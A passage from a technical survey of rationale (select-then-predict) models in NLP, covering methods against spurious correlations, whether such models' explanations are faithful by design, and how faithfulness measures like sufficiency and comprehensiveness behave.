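| Palate | Smell | 80% | 70% | 75% |
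| Palate | Palate | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The relevant phrase has the same relationship to the label at both breweries, while the spurious phrase's relationship changes. Groups of data collected under different conditions, like these two breweries, are called environments. Other information could also show which phrase is relevant, such as ratings for the other aspects, tokens marked by people, or a description of the task.

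### Penalising links that change between environments

INVRAT, the method of Chang and colleagues, trains two predictors on the selected tokens. One receives only the tokens, and the other also receives the environment. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the link between the selected tokens and the label must differ between environments. The selector therefore minimises

L + λ h(L − Lₑ)

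where L is the loss without the environment, Lₑ is the loss with it, and h is an increasing function such as max(t, 0).

In the brewery example, when the column rates smell, the palate phrase gives L = 0.423 and Lₑ = 0.413, a gap of only 0.010. The smell phrase gives 0.562 for both, so the selector picks it only if λ is above about 14. If the palate phrase agreed with the label in 70% of one brewery's reviews and 100% of the other's, a λ of 1.2 would be enough. The method therefore works best when the environments differ sharply, and it cannot detect a spurious phrase whose link to the label is the same in every environment.

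The environments need not differ in how people write about palate. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the smell sentence, the palate sentence and the overall verdict each predict the smell rating with 90% accuracy. They then raise the share of beers with a favourable smell sentence from 50% to 60%. A favourable overall verdict now correctly predicts a positive smell rating 92.6% of the time, and an unfavourable one correctly predicts a negative rating 86.7% of the time. The smell sentence stays 90% accurate whether it is favourable or unfavourable, because they assume that it causes the rating in the same way in every environment. If one environment had stricter raters, that assumption would fail and the penalty could apply to the relevant sentence.

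The first test of INVRAT used IMDB film reviews with a comma or full stop planted at the start of each sentence. The choice of mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. Lei and colleagues' original design selected the planted marks in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy, while INVRAT never selected them and reached 87.1%.

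The beer experiment was closer to a real problem. Chang and colleagues used a regression much like the earlier filter, but they trained on the reviews where the other ratings best predicted the target rating. They put the reviews with the smallest prediction errors in one environment and those with somewhat larger errors in the other. The table gives each method's overlap F1 with human rationales when it kept 20 words.

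| Aspect | Original design | With complement predictor | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Smell | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

Accuracy would not have revealed these differences. On look, the model with the complement predictor classified 82.6% of validation reviews correctly and INVRAT 81.3%, although INVRAT's overlap was almost four times as high. INVRAT's advantage also depended on how many words were kept. With ten, it was no better than the complement predictor on smell.

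The experiment shows that INVRAT can make good use of environments, but building them required ratings for the other aspects and knowledge that those aspects were the likely source of confusion. Chang and colleagues suggest the brand of beer as a more natural environment but did not test it.

### Replacing environments with causal assumptions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, use a single environment. They score each selected token by how much the probability of the correct label y falls when the token is dropped:

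score = P(y | token kept) − P(y | token dropped)

The rest of the selection stays the same. They interpret the score as the probability that the token is both necessary and sufficient for the label, given the other selected tokens. This rests on a causal diagram in which a person marks the important words in a text and then assigns the label from those words alone. It also needs three assumptions:

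- **Consistency.** The label observed with a selection is the label that would have resulted from imposing that selection.
- **Ignorability.** Given the text, no hidden factor influences both the selection and the label.
- **Monotonicity.** Replacing a correct choice about a token with a wrong one never changes a wrong label into the right one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity may fail, especially during training. Without monotonicity, the score (or zero, if the score is negative) is only a lower bound on the probability. During training, the method randomly samples some of the selected tokens, drops them one at a time, and rewards the selector for high scores.

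The method's weakness is that it gets both probabilities from its own predictor, which learned them from the labels. It has to do this because a dataset has one label per review and no record of the rating a drinker would have given if the palate phrase had not counted. A predictor that has learned the proportions in the 800 reviews gives a positive label a probability of 0.94 when both phrases are favourable. Dropping the palate phrase lowers this to 0.75, and dropping the smell phrase lowers it to 0.85. The spurious palate phrase therefore gets a higher score than the smell phrase, 0.19 compared with 0.09.

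The method still did well in experiments. On ordinary beer reviews with 10% of tokens kept, adding the causal term to an information-bottleneck model raised overlap F1 from 30.1 to 39.0 on smell, from 23.6 to 26.5 on palate and from 26.8 to 28.0 on look. Zhang and colleagues also planted a punctuation mark that matched the label in 80% of training reviews. The next table shows how often each method selected it.

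| Method | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Information bottleneck | 97.6% | 23.2% |
| FR | 41.2% | 11.6% |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 7.2% |
| Information bottleneck with causal term | 37.9% | 3.0% |

The causal term clearly helped, but it did not fully stop the selector from choosing the planted mark. FR, which has neither environments nor a causal term, did nearly as well on smell. The mark was equally predictive for both aspects, so its predictive strength doesn't explain why every method selected it more often for smell. The causal term may be a useful regulariser even where its causal interpretation does not hold.

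*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes a different test for a single dataset. It argues that removing relevant text changes the probability of the label given the remaining text, while removing noise or spurious text does not. Selecting by this test improved overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4% over several recent methods. But the test requires the relevant text to make the spurious text redundant. The 800 reviews don't meet this requirement, because removing the spurious palate phrase lowers the label's probability from 0.94 to 0.75.

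### Sparse features from one source: IMO

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *IMO*, also train on a single source, but they mostly mask features instead of tokens. A feature here is one of the several hundred numbers in a token's vector. For each feature i, the mask learns a weight rᵢ and a threshold sᵢ:

mᵢ = rᵢ if |rᵢ| ≥ sᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The model multiplies every token's vector by this mask, which removes the same features from all tokens. A penalty of Σ exp(−sᵢ) raises the thresholds, which removes more features. Training starts with a mask on the top layer of a pretrained transformer, freezes it, then adds masks to lower layers one at a time. Feng and colleagues keep whichever version does best on validation data from the source domain.

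The method also weights tokens. For a two-class task, each token's weight is the dot product of the top mask and the token's masked vector, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the token vectors. This weighting resembles a soft gate, so it doesn't show which tokens the classifier didn't need.

Feng and colleagues trained on one of four sentiment datasets and tested on the other three. The table gives the average accuracy on the three unseen datasets for BART, a pretrained transformer, with and without IMO.

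| Training data | BART | BART with IMO |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 82.1% | 92.7% |
| Amazon product reviews | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Yelp business reviews | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| Tweets | 84.9% | 90.0% |
| All 12 transfers | 85.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, averaged 88.7% with a few examples in its prompt. The largest gain was from IMDB to tweets, where accuracy rose from 68.5% to 89.6%.

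The token weights and the masks both improved accuracy. In a separate set of runs, average accuracy was 85.9% with neither, 89.0% with only the token weights, 88.5% with only the masks and 91.8% with both. The order of training mattered even more. Accuracy fell to 73.3% when training started with the lowest layer and to 71.9% when all the masks were trained at once. These large losses suggest that sparsity alone is not enough to find the relevant features.

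Feng and colleagues call the surviving features invariant, although the training loss never compares two domains. It consists of the classification loss on the source data, the sparsity penalty and, for tasks with more than two classes, a term that keeps the class masks different. The claim of invariance therefore depends on their assumptions that some features cause the label in the same way in every domain, that the label has no effect on the text, and that other features add no information about the label once the causal ones are known. Under these assumptions, removing a non-causal feature lowers the penalty without raising the classification loss.

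These assumptions are doubtful for reviews. The person who writes a review usually also chooses the rating, and Chang and colleagues treat the smell rating as influencing the overall verdict. In the 800 reviews, a mask that could keep only one of the two features would keep palate, which gives the lower loss.

For more direct evidence, Feng and colleagues compared masks trained separately on different datasets and found cosine similarities between 0.68 and 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers also trained a classifier on only the features that the mask had removed. Trained on Yelp, this classifier scored 89.0% on Yelp and 11.2 points lower on tweets, while IMO scored 95.9% on Yelp and 4.3 points lower on tweets.

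This suggests that the removed features transfer less well, but they are not simply spurious. The same classifier still got about 81% right on IMDB, 85% on Amazon and 78% on tweets, so the mask had discarded plenty of useful sentiment information. The out-of-domain scores are good evidence that IMO transfers well between these datasets, but they don't establish that its features are invariant, since the datasets may also share spurious correlations.

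### Background knowledge from a language model

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method from the opening section, uses GPT-4o as a source of outside knowledge. Given a definition of the task and some unlabeled training examples, GPT-4o proposes patterns that are supposed to be irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as short code that checks, for example, whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". Running the code on 5,000 examples shows how strongly the pattern correlates with each label.

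For MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, GPT-4o generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these for correlation with a label, checked the results on held-out examples, and kept the ten that ranked highest on strength, frequency and precision. For CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the same process reduced 1,695 patterns to ten.

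GPT-4o also makes the edits that test whether a classifier uses each pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label still applies. In a human audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the label. The classifier counts as using a pattern if the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label.

| Dataset | Patterns kept | Tested with edits | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
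|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| IMDB | 10 | 8 | 0 | not tested |
| SST-2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | not tested |

The largest effect on MNLI came from sentence pairs with more than two words in common. Editing out the overlap lowered the probability of "follows from" by 15 points on average. The one pattern that neither model appeared to use had only 27 usable edits and an average drop of 7.4 points, so the test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

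The edits show which patterns a classifier uses, but not whether it should use them. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic. Other patterns, such as mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, are much more likely to be shortcuts. On film reviews, GPT-4o was told to find irrelevant patterns but proposed sentiment words. The edits had almost no effect there, but they had to preserve the sentiment, so this result shows only that BERT could recognise the sentiment in other wording.

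Outside knowledge of this kind can still replace some human labelling. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced using nine of the ten patterns. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. An earlier study using hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%.

### What labels alone can settle

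A selector can use texts and labels alone to estimate how well a word predicts the label and whether it adds information beyond the other words. But it can't rule out a predictive word as irrelevant without an assumption about how spurious words differ from relevant ones, and it can fail badly when that assumption is wrong.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a reference model's mistakes to divide one dataset into environments, then looks for features whose link to the label is the same in each. It includes a proof that this division gives the sharpest possible contrast if the reference model relies only on spurious features.

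Lin and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, using the same proportions as in the 800 reviews. Shape was relevant and colour spurious in one version of the dataset, and the roles were reversed in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Shape is relevant | Colour is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
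| Inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| True environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Trained on the relevant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Inferring the environments worked almost as well as possible when shape was relevant, but did far worse than ordinary training when colour was relevant. The same bias towards shape produced both results. Nobody could have told from the training labels which result to expect, because the pooled data had the same distribution of shape, colour and label in both versions.

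## Is a prediction made only from selected tokens faithful by design?

In a select-then-predict model, a reader can see which words the predictor received, even when the selector keeps the wrong ones. Supporters regard this as the main advantage of these models. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls it certification of exclusion, meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". Jain and colleagues describe their FRESH pipeline as "faithful by construction" for the same reason, and *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) calls classifiers trained only on rationales "inherently faithful".

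A predictor that receives only the selected tokens cannot use the others directly, however complicated it is. Attention weights don't guarantee this, because a token with a low weight can still affect the prediction considerably.

### What the guarantee requires

Let x be the tokens of a text, z the mask and f the predictor. The prediction is

ŷ = f(z ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means that each token is kept or dropped according to its mask value. If two texts have the same tokens wherever z is 1, then f receives the same input for both and gives the same output. With z held fixed, changing a dropped token therefore can't change the prediction. This argument needs three conditions:

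- The mask is hard. A gate of 0.1 still passes on the token, and so does any fractional value from HardKuma.
- The mask acts before any layer that mixes information between tokens.
- The predictor has no other input computed from the dropped tokens, such as a summary vector of the whole text.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. Jain and colleagues point out that in a transformer or a bidirectional recurrent network, the vector at one position can hold information from every other token. Suppose a layer replaces each token's vector with 60% of itself and 40% of its neighbour's. In the toy classifier, "performances" contributes +2, "lackluster" −1 and "superb" +3. After this layer, the vector for "performances" contributes 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 in "lackluster performances" and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 in "superb performances". A mask applied after the layer could show the reader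 only "performances" in both cases, even though the hidden word changed the score by 1.6.

A selector can safely score tokens using vectors that mix in information from other tokens, as long as the predictor starts again from only the embeddings of the kept tokens.

### What the choice of tokens gives away

The guarantee applies only when z is fixed, but the selector s computes z from the whole text. The complete model is f(s(x) ⊙ x), so changing a dropped token can change which tokens the selector keeps and thereby change the prediction.

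If the predictor receives a blank for every dropped token, it also receives the whole mask. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to keep 10 tokens out of 100, so the mask can carry about 44 bits, and a two-class label needs only one. Removing the blanks hides the original positions, and keeping the same number of tokens in every text makes the count uninformative. But the selector's choice of words still depends on the words it dropped.

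Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from its mask, without any of the words. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
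| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Another test used only the length of the rationale and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. These features predicted the decision better than the same features of the full text in all nine comparisons, though often by only a point or two.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, neither test proves that the predictors used these signals. Some of these signals may have a harmless cause, such as reviewers tending to put praise and complaints in different places. FRESH also scored above chance, although its selector is never trained to help the predictor.

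In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) give the exact conditions under which a selection reveals nothing beyond the selected values. A selector has label leakage if, given the selected values, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label. It has feature leakage if that knowledge changes the probabilities of the unselected values.

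In one example, two numbers are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The selector keeps the first number if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and neither if both are 0. The predictor is then always right, although the selector keeps only 37.5% of the numbers on average. A single 1 should leave the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2, but here the predictor can work out the sum from the 1's position.

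Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone. Ordinary selectors don't meet this condition, even when their choices are sensible. For example, if a selector always keeps the strongest sentiment word, keeping "good" reveals that the review doesn't contain "superb". Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that met the condition.

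The paper's own method, SUWR, does. It starts with nothing selected and repeatedly decides whether to stop or select more, using only the values it has already selected. It can't take back a selection. The drawback for text is that the selector has to pick its first positions in a review without seeing any of the words.

### A selector that nobody understands

Jain and colleagues claim only that their rationales are faithful to the final classifier. Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) that this leaves too much unexplained.

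They imagine a classifier that reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive. A selector then keeps the three most positive words if the decision was positive, or the three most negative if it was negative. A second classifier predicts the label from those three words. The rationale looks sensible, and the second classifier receives nothing else, but the decision came from the first classifier, which remains a black box. A single neural selector could learn to do the same without an explicit first classifier.

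Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding the selector is no better than accepting an ordinary prediction at face value. They compare the rationale to an image classifier's last internal vector, which also determines the output but which few people would call an explanation. The comparison goes a little too far, because people can read a rationale, unlike the vector, and notice that it consists of "Posting" and "Host".

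Zheng and colleagues trained HardKuma and the REINFORCE design on five-class SST to test whether people could anticipate a selector's choices. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. The rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE. In one sentence, it changed when "writer" was replaced with "author". With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

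Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of the models' decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Under that assumption, these changes would be evidence of unfaithfulness. But the assumption suits attribution methods better than select-then-predict models. When a selector's choice changes, the predictor receives different words, and a faithful display has to show the change. The experiment is good evidence that selectors are erratic and hard to predict, but it doesn't undermine the certification that the predictor did not receive the excluded words.

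### What readers take a highlight to mean

A faithful rationale can still mislead people about how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" is a strong negative signal in the training data, and changing it to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. The selector, trained to imitate human rationales, passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which classifies the review as negative. A reader concludes that the model gave too much weight to one mild complaint, when the real cause was the word "Iran".

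Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. Such a selector needs no hidden code, because "disappointed" is ordinary evidence for a negative label. The guarantee that the predictor did not use excluded tokens also holds, because the predictor never received "Iran".

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people usually understand highlighted text either as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything the decision was based on, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision already made. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither when both modules train on the task. The text may not be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have made a decision, and it isn't evidence for a prior decision, because the official prediction comes after the selection. A selector with no access to the task could produce a true summary, but they knew of no model that worked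 this way.

Their alternative is to make the order explicit, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify:

1. The classifier predicts a label from the full text.
2. A selector picks tokens that support this label.
3. The classifier runs on those tokens alone, to confirm that it gives the same label.

The selector can't influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't fall. But the classifier has read the whole input, so this method can't guarantee that the unselected tokens played no part in the prediction. The check in step 3 is also weak, since many selections will pass it. For example, the word "nice" might confirm a positive prediction for a long, mixed product review but explain little about why the classifier made it.

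Jacovi and Goldberg therefore look for words that tip the decision from one label to another. Their classifier had labelled a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. It gave the correct label when the headline was removed. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error. This shows a developer which words to investigate, but not everything the classifier used.

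### Measuring a degree of unfaithfulness

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, measures how much a predictor relies on an understanding with its own selector. The degree of unfaithfulness is

u = accuracy of the trained predictor − accuracy of a separate classifier

with both tested on the same selected tokens. As with EVAL-X, a large gap suggests that the choice of tokens carries extra information, but the separate classifier here was a BERT model trained on full texts.

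Holvoet tested an information-bottleneck model on FEVER, where the input is a claim followed by a document that supports or refutes it. The task requires the claim, and a classifier trained on the documents alone reached only 56% on test data. Holvoet trained some selectors normally, some with a penalty for keeping words from the claim, and some with a remedy described below. The table gives validation results, with averages calculated from the individual runs.

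| Training | Text kept | Runs | Share of claim kept | Accuracy | Average u (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 7 | 2–90% | 78–87% | 0.21 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Normal | 20% | 7 | 4–94% | 86–88% | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.37) |
| Penalty on the claim | 10% | 5 | 0–49% | 70–82% | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) |
| Penalty on the claim | 20% | 5 | 0–2% | 70–82% | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.33) |
| With remedy | 10% | 5 | 59–90% | 77–85% | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.20) |
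| With remedy | 20% | 5 | 78–99% | 87–89% | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.08) |

The best models with the penalty kept none of the claim but were right 82% of the time. On the same tokens, the separate classifier was right 49% of the time. The normal runs are more worrying, because they had no penalty for keeping the claim. One kept 4% of the claim and reached 86% accuracy, with a u of 0.37. Another with the same random seed, but half as much text, kept 90% of the claim and had a u of only 0.03.

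Jethani and colleagues warn that a full-text classifier is not an ideal judge of masked inputs. This limitation can't explain the whole gap, since the same classifier scored up to 88% on fragments that included most of the claim. The 56% baseline is also independent evidence that the selections carried information about the missing claim.

The selected tokens may have carried the information by matching words in the claim, rather than through an arbitrary code. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", one penalised selector kept "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. The predictor could use the matches as a sign of support, but a reader who saw only those words couldn't tell what the claim was. Other rationales were stranger, including one that consisted almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia". Holvoet looked for a pattern behind them and found none.

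The remedy is an extra loss, the squared difference between the trained predictor's raw scores and the separate classifier's raw scores on the selected tokens. Adding it lowered u and made selectors keep more of the claim. Holvoet reports that accuracy stayed similar, but the individual runs suggest that the extra loss reduces accuracy when rationales are short. Average test accuracy fell from 79% to 74% when the models kept 10% of the text, and rose from 85% to 86% when they kept 20%.

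A low u does not rule out a dominant selector. Any competent classifier would label "disappointed" negative, so u could be zero even for a model whose prediction actually depended on "Iran". The experiments also cover only one select-then-predict design. Results on a second dataset, MultiRC, are harder to interpret because the models were right only about 60% of the time.

These failures are easier to judge if faithfulness is treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They say that a method claimed to be inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any other explanation method. They also think it unproductive to reject a method over one counterexample, since researchers can find one for almost any method. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind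 of input. Holvoet's measure assesses faithfulness for a particular model and task. It gives one number for the whole trained model, so readers can't use it to decide whether to trust the rationale for a single text.

### What a reader may infer

The next table assumes that a model meets all three conditions for certification of exclusion.

| Inference from a rationale | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
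| With the selection held fixed, changing a dropped word would not change the prediction. | Yes | The predictor's input would stay the same. |
| The selected input was enough for this predictor to give this label. | Yes | The predictor received nothing else. |
| Changing a dropped word in the original text would not change the prediction. | No | The selector might then keep different words. |
| Every kept word affected the prediction. | No | The predictor may ignore some of what it receives. |
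| The predictor relied on the meaning of the kept words. | No | It may have used their number, their positions or a learned code. |
| A person or another classifier would choose the same label from these words. | No | The predictor may have adapted to its own selector. |
| The dropped words played no part in the decision. | No | The selector processed them when it chose what to keep. |
| The selector kept these words because they determined the label. | No | It may have reached a decision from other words first. |

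## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

A full-text classifier reads every token, so a rationale that an attribution method selects needs testing. The usual tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, take little compute and need no human labels, but they run the classifier on text with tokens removed, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Keep the rationale, then delete it

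DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard scores for ERASER. Both use the probability p that the classifier gives to the label it predicted for the full text, whether or not that label is correct:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because it supports the prediction without the other words, and high comprehensiveness, because the other words cannot replace it. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities:

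| Input | Probability of the predicted label |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Rationale alone | 0.85 |
| Text without the rationale | 0.60 |
| Blank text | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Either score can be negative if removing words raises the classifier's confidence.

Attribution methods score every token, so the tester has to decide how many tokens count as the rationale. ERASER either sets this number to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset or repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and it depends on the whole ranking.

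DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for randomly ranked tokens. On Movie Reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, compared with 0.187 and 0.093 for LIME. On Evidence Inference, attention weights had a sufficiency of −0.023, which would look excellent on its own, but random rankings scored −0.026. Comprehensiveness was also almost the same, at −0.002 for attention weights and −0.001 for random rankings.

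### What a blank text scores

It is hard to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.30 is large without knowing how far the probability could have fallen. In the example, deleting every word lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.40. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, call this drop the null difference and use it to rescale both scores:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference = 1 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.875

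normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75

Higher is now better for both, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 are clipped.

The correction matters most when a classifier favours one label by default. In a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, annotators marked nothing in "makes sense . have a good one ." because it contains no attack. The classifier also predicted "no attack" for a blank text, so the empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Carton and colleagues found that, after normalisation, rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than a blank text.

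Normalised scores become unstable when the null difference, the gap between the full-text and blank-text scores, is small. If the full text scores 0.90, the rationale 0.89 and a blank text 0.88, normalised sufficiency is 0.5, even though the rationale scores only 0.01 below the full text. If the blank text scores as high as the full text, the formula divides by zero.

AOPC scores are also hard to compare between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the lowest and highest possible scores depend on how a model works internally. One classifier may therefore score higher because its range is different, not because its explanation is better. The paper rescales each score by the model's own limits, but finding those limits takes a lot of computation.

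### Opposite verdicts on the same rationales

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank two rationales in opposite orders. For example, a classifier might give the review "superb acting, and the ending did not disappoint" a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure) for the positive label.

| Rationale | Probability when kept alone | Probability when deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
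|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| not | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

"Superb" does better on sufficiency because it is clear praise even on its own, while "not" does better on comprehensiveness because deleting it turns praise for the ending into a complaint.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common tests: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change predicted from the attribution scores and the actual change. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for a test that counts how many important tokens must be removed before the label flips. Explanations that do best on that test can have the worst sufficiency.

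Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts are not measurement errors. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word is enough for the prediction, and the general definition of faithfulness doesn't specify which. They think the choice of test should depend on how people will use the explanation. For example, US lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons and may not leave one out, which narrows the choice of test but doesn't fully determine it.

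This is a sensible way to choose between tests, but it assumes that the classifier's response to altered text is informative.

### The unfamiliar-input objection

A classifier trained on complete reviews may behave oddly when given three isolated words or a page of blanks. If its predicted probability falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar form of the text rather than the loss of evidence. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still lists this as a concern about sufficiency.

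Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. For one fixed classifier, removing the words undoubtedly changed the output. People expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data, but they are concerned that the size of the change also depends on the classifier's random starting weights and on other choices made before training, because these affect its response to unfamiliar text.

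They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with BERT's mask token, which leaves an input that never occurred in training. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a positive probability of 0.95. If its output for the mask token is 0.50, the comprehensiveness of "excellent" is 0.45. With another random seed, the output for the mask token might be 0.90 and the comprehensiveness 0.05, even though the two models could have learned exactly the same thing about "excellent".

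How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from SST-2 sentences using different methods and measured BERT's accuracy. Accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens. Since the missing words were the same, the difference came from how the model handled the gaps.

The proposed remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. It also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. The next table gives each score before and after the change in training, with probabilities multiplied by 100. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs. Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction, and random search tries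 many random masks and keeps the one with the best score.

| Method | Sufficiency on SNLI (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness on BoolQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 → 27.1 | 52.0 → 36.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 → 31.0 | 29.9 → 15.5 |
| Random search | −1.5 → 15.4 | 55.8 → 31.6 |

On SNLI, Anchors was clearly better than LIME when the classifier was trained in the ordinary way, but clearly worse when it was trained with counterfactual training. The ranking of explanation methods can therefore depend on whether the classifier was trained on incomplete texts.

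Hase and colleagues attribute the worse scores to the loss of an artefact, namely that it is easier to find a subset of words that pushes the probability to 0 or 1 when the text is unfamiliar to the classifier. Another possible reason is that a classifier trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence remains, so deleting the best words should hurt its predictions less, even if unfamiliar text had not affected the earlier scores.

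The random search results give reason to doubt sufficiency as a measure of faithfulness. Random search, which tries masks until one works, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On Evidence Inference, a more efficient search found words that made the classifier about 20 points more confident than the full text did, both before and after counterfactual training. Such words are sufficient by definition, but the classifier may not have relied on them for its original prediction.

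### Making masked text familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, answer the objection with a similar change to training and then test whether it worked. They fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked. For each masked text, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens at random. They measure faithfulness on this same classifier. An older approach, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the supposedly important tokens from the data and trains a new classifier, so it tests a different model from the one in use.

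Masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts across 16 datasets, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on synthetic reasoning tasks were unstable. Madsen and colleagues also tested the models on fully masked texts, where a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning matched it.

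Partly masked texts needed a statistical test, because nobody knows how accurate a classifier should be on them. Madsen and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then checked whether its activations on test texts, masked according to each explanation, fell within the same range. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A few datasets failed when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of such texts in the validation sample. Passing the test doesn't prove that the masked texts are familiar to the model, but testing for familiarity is much better than assuming it.

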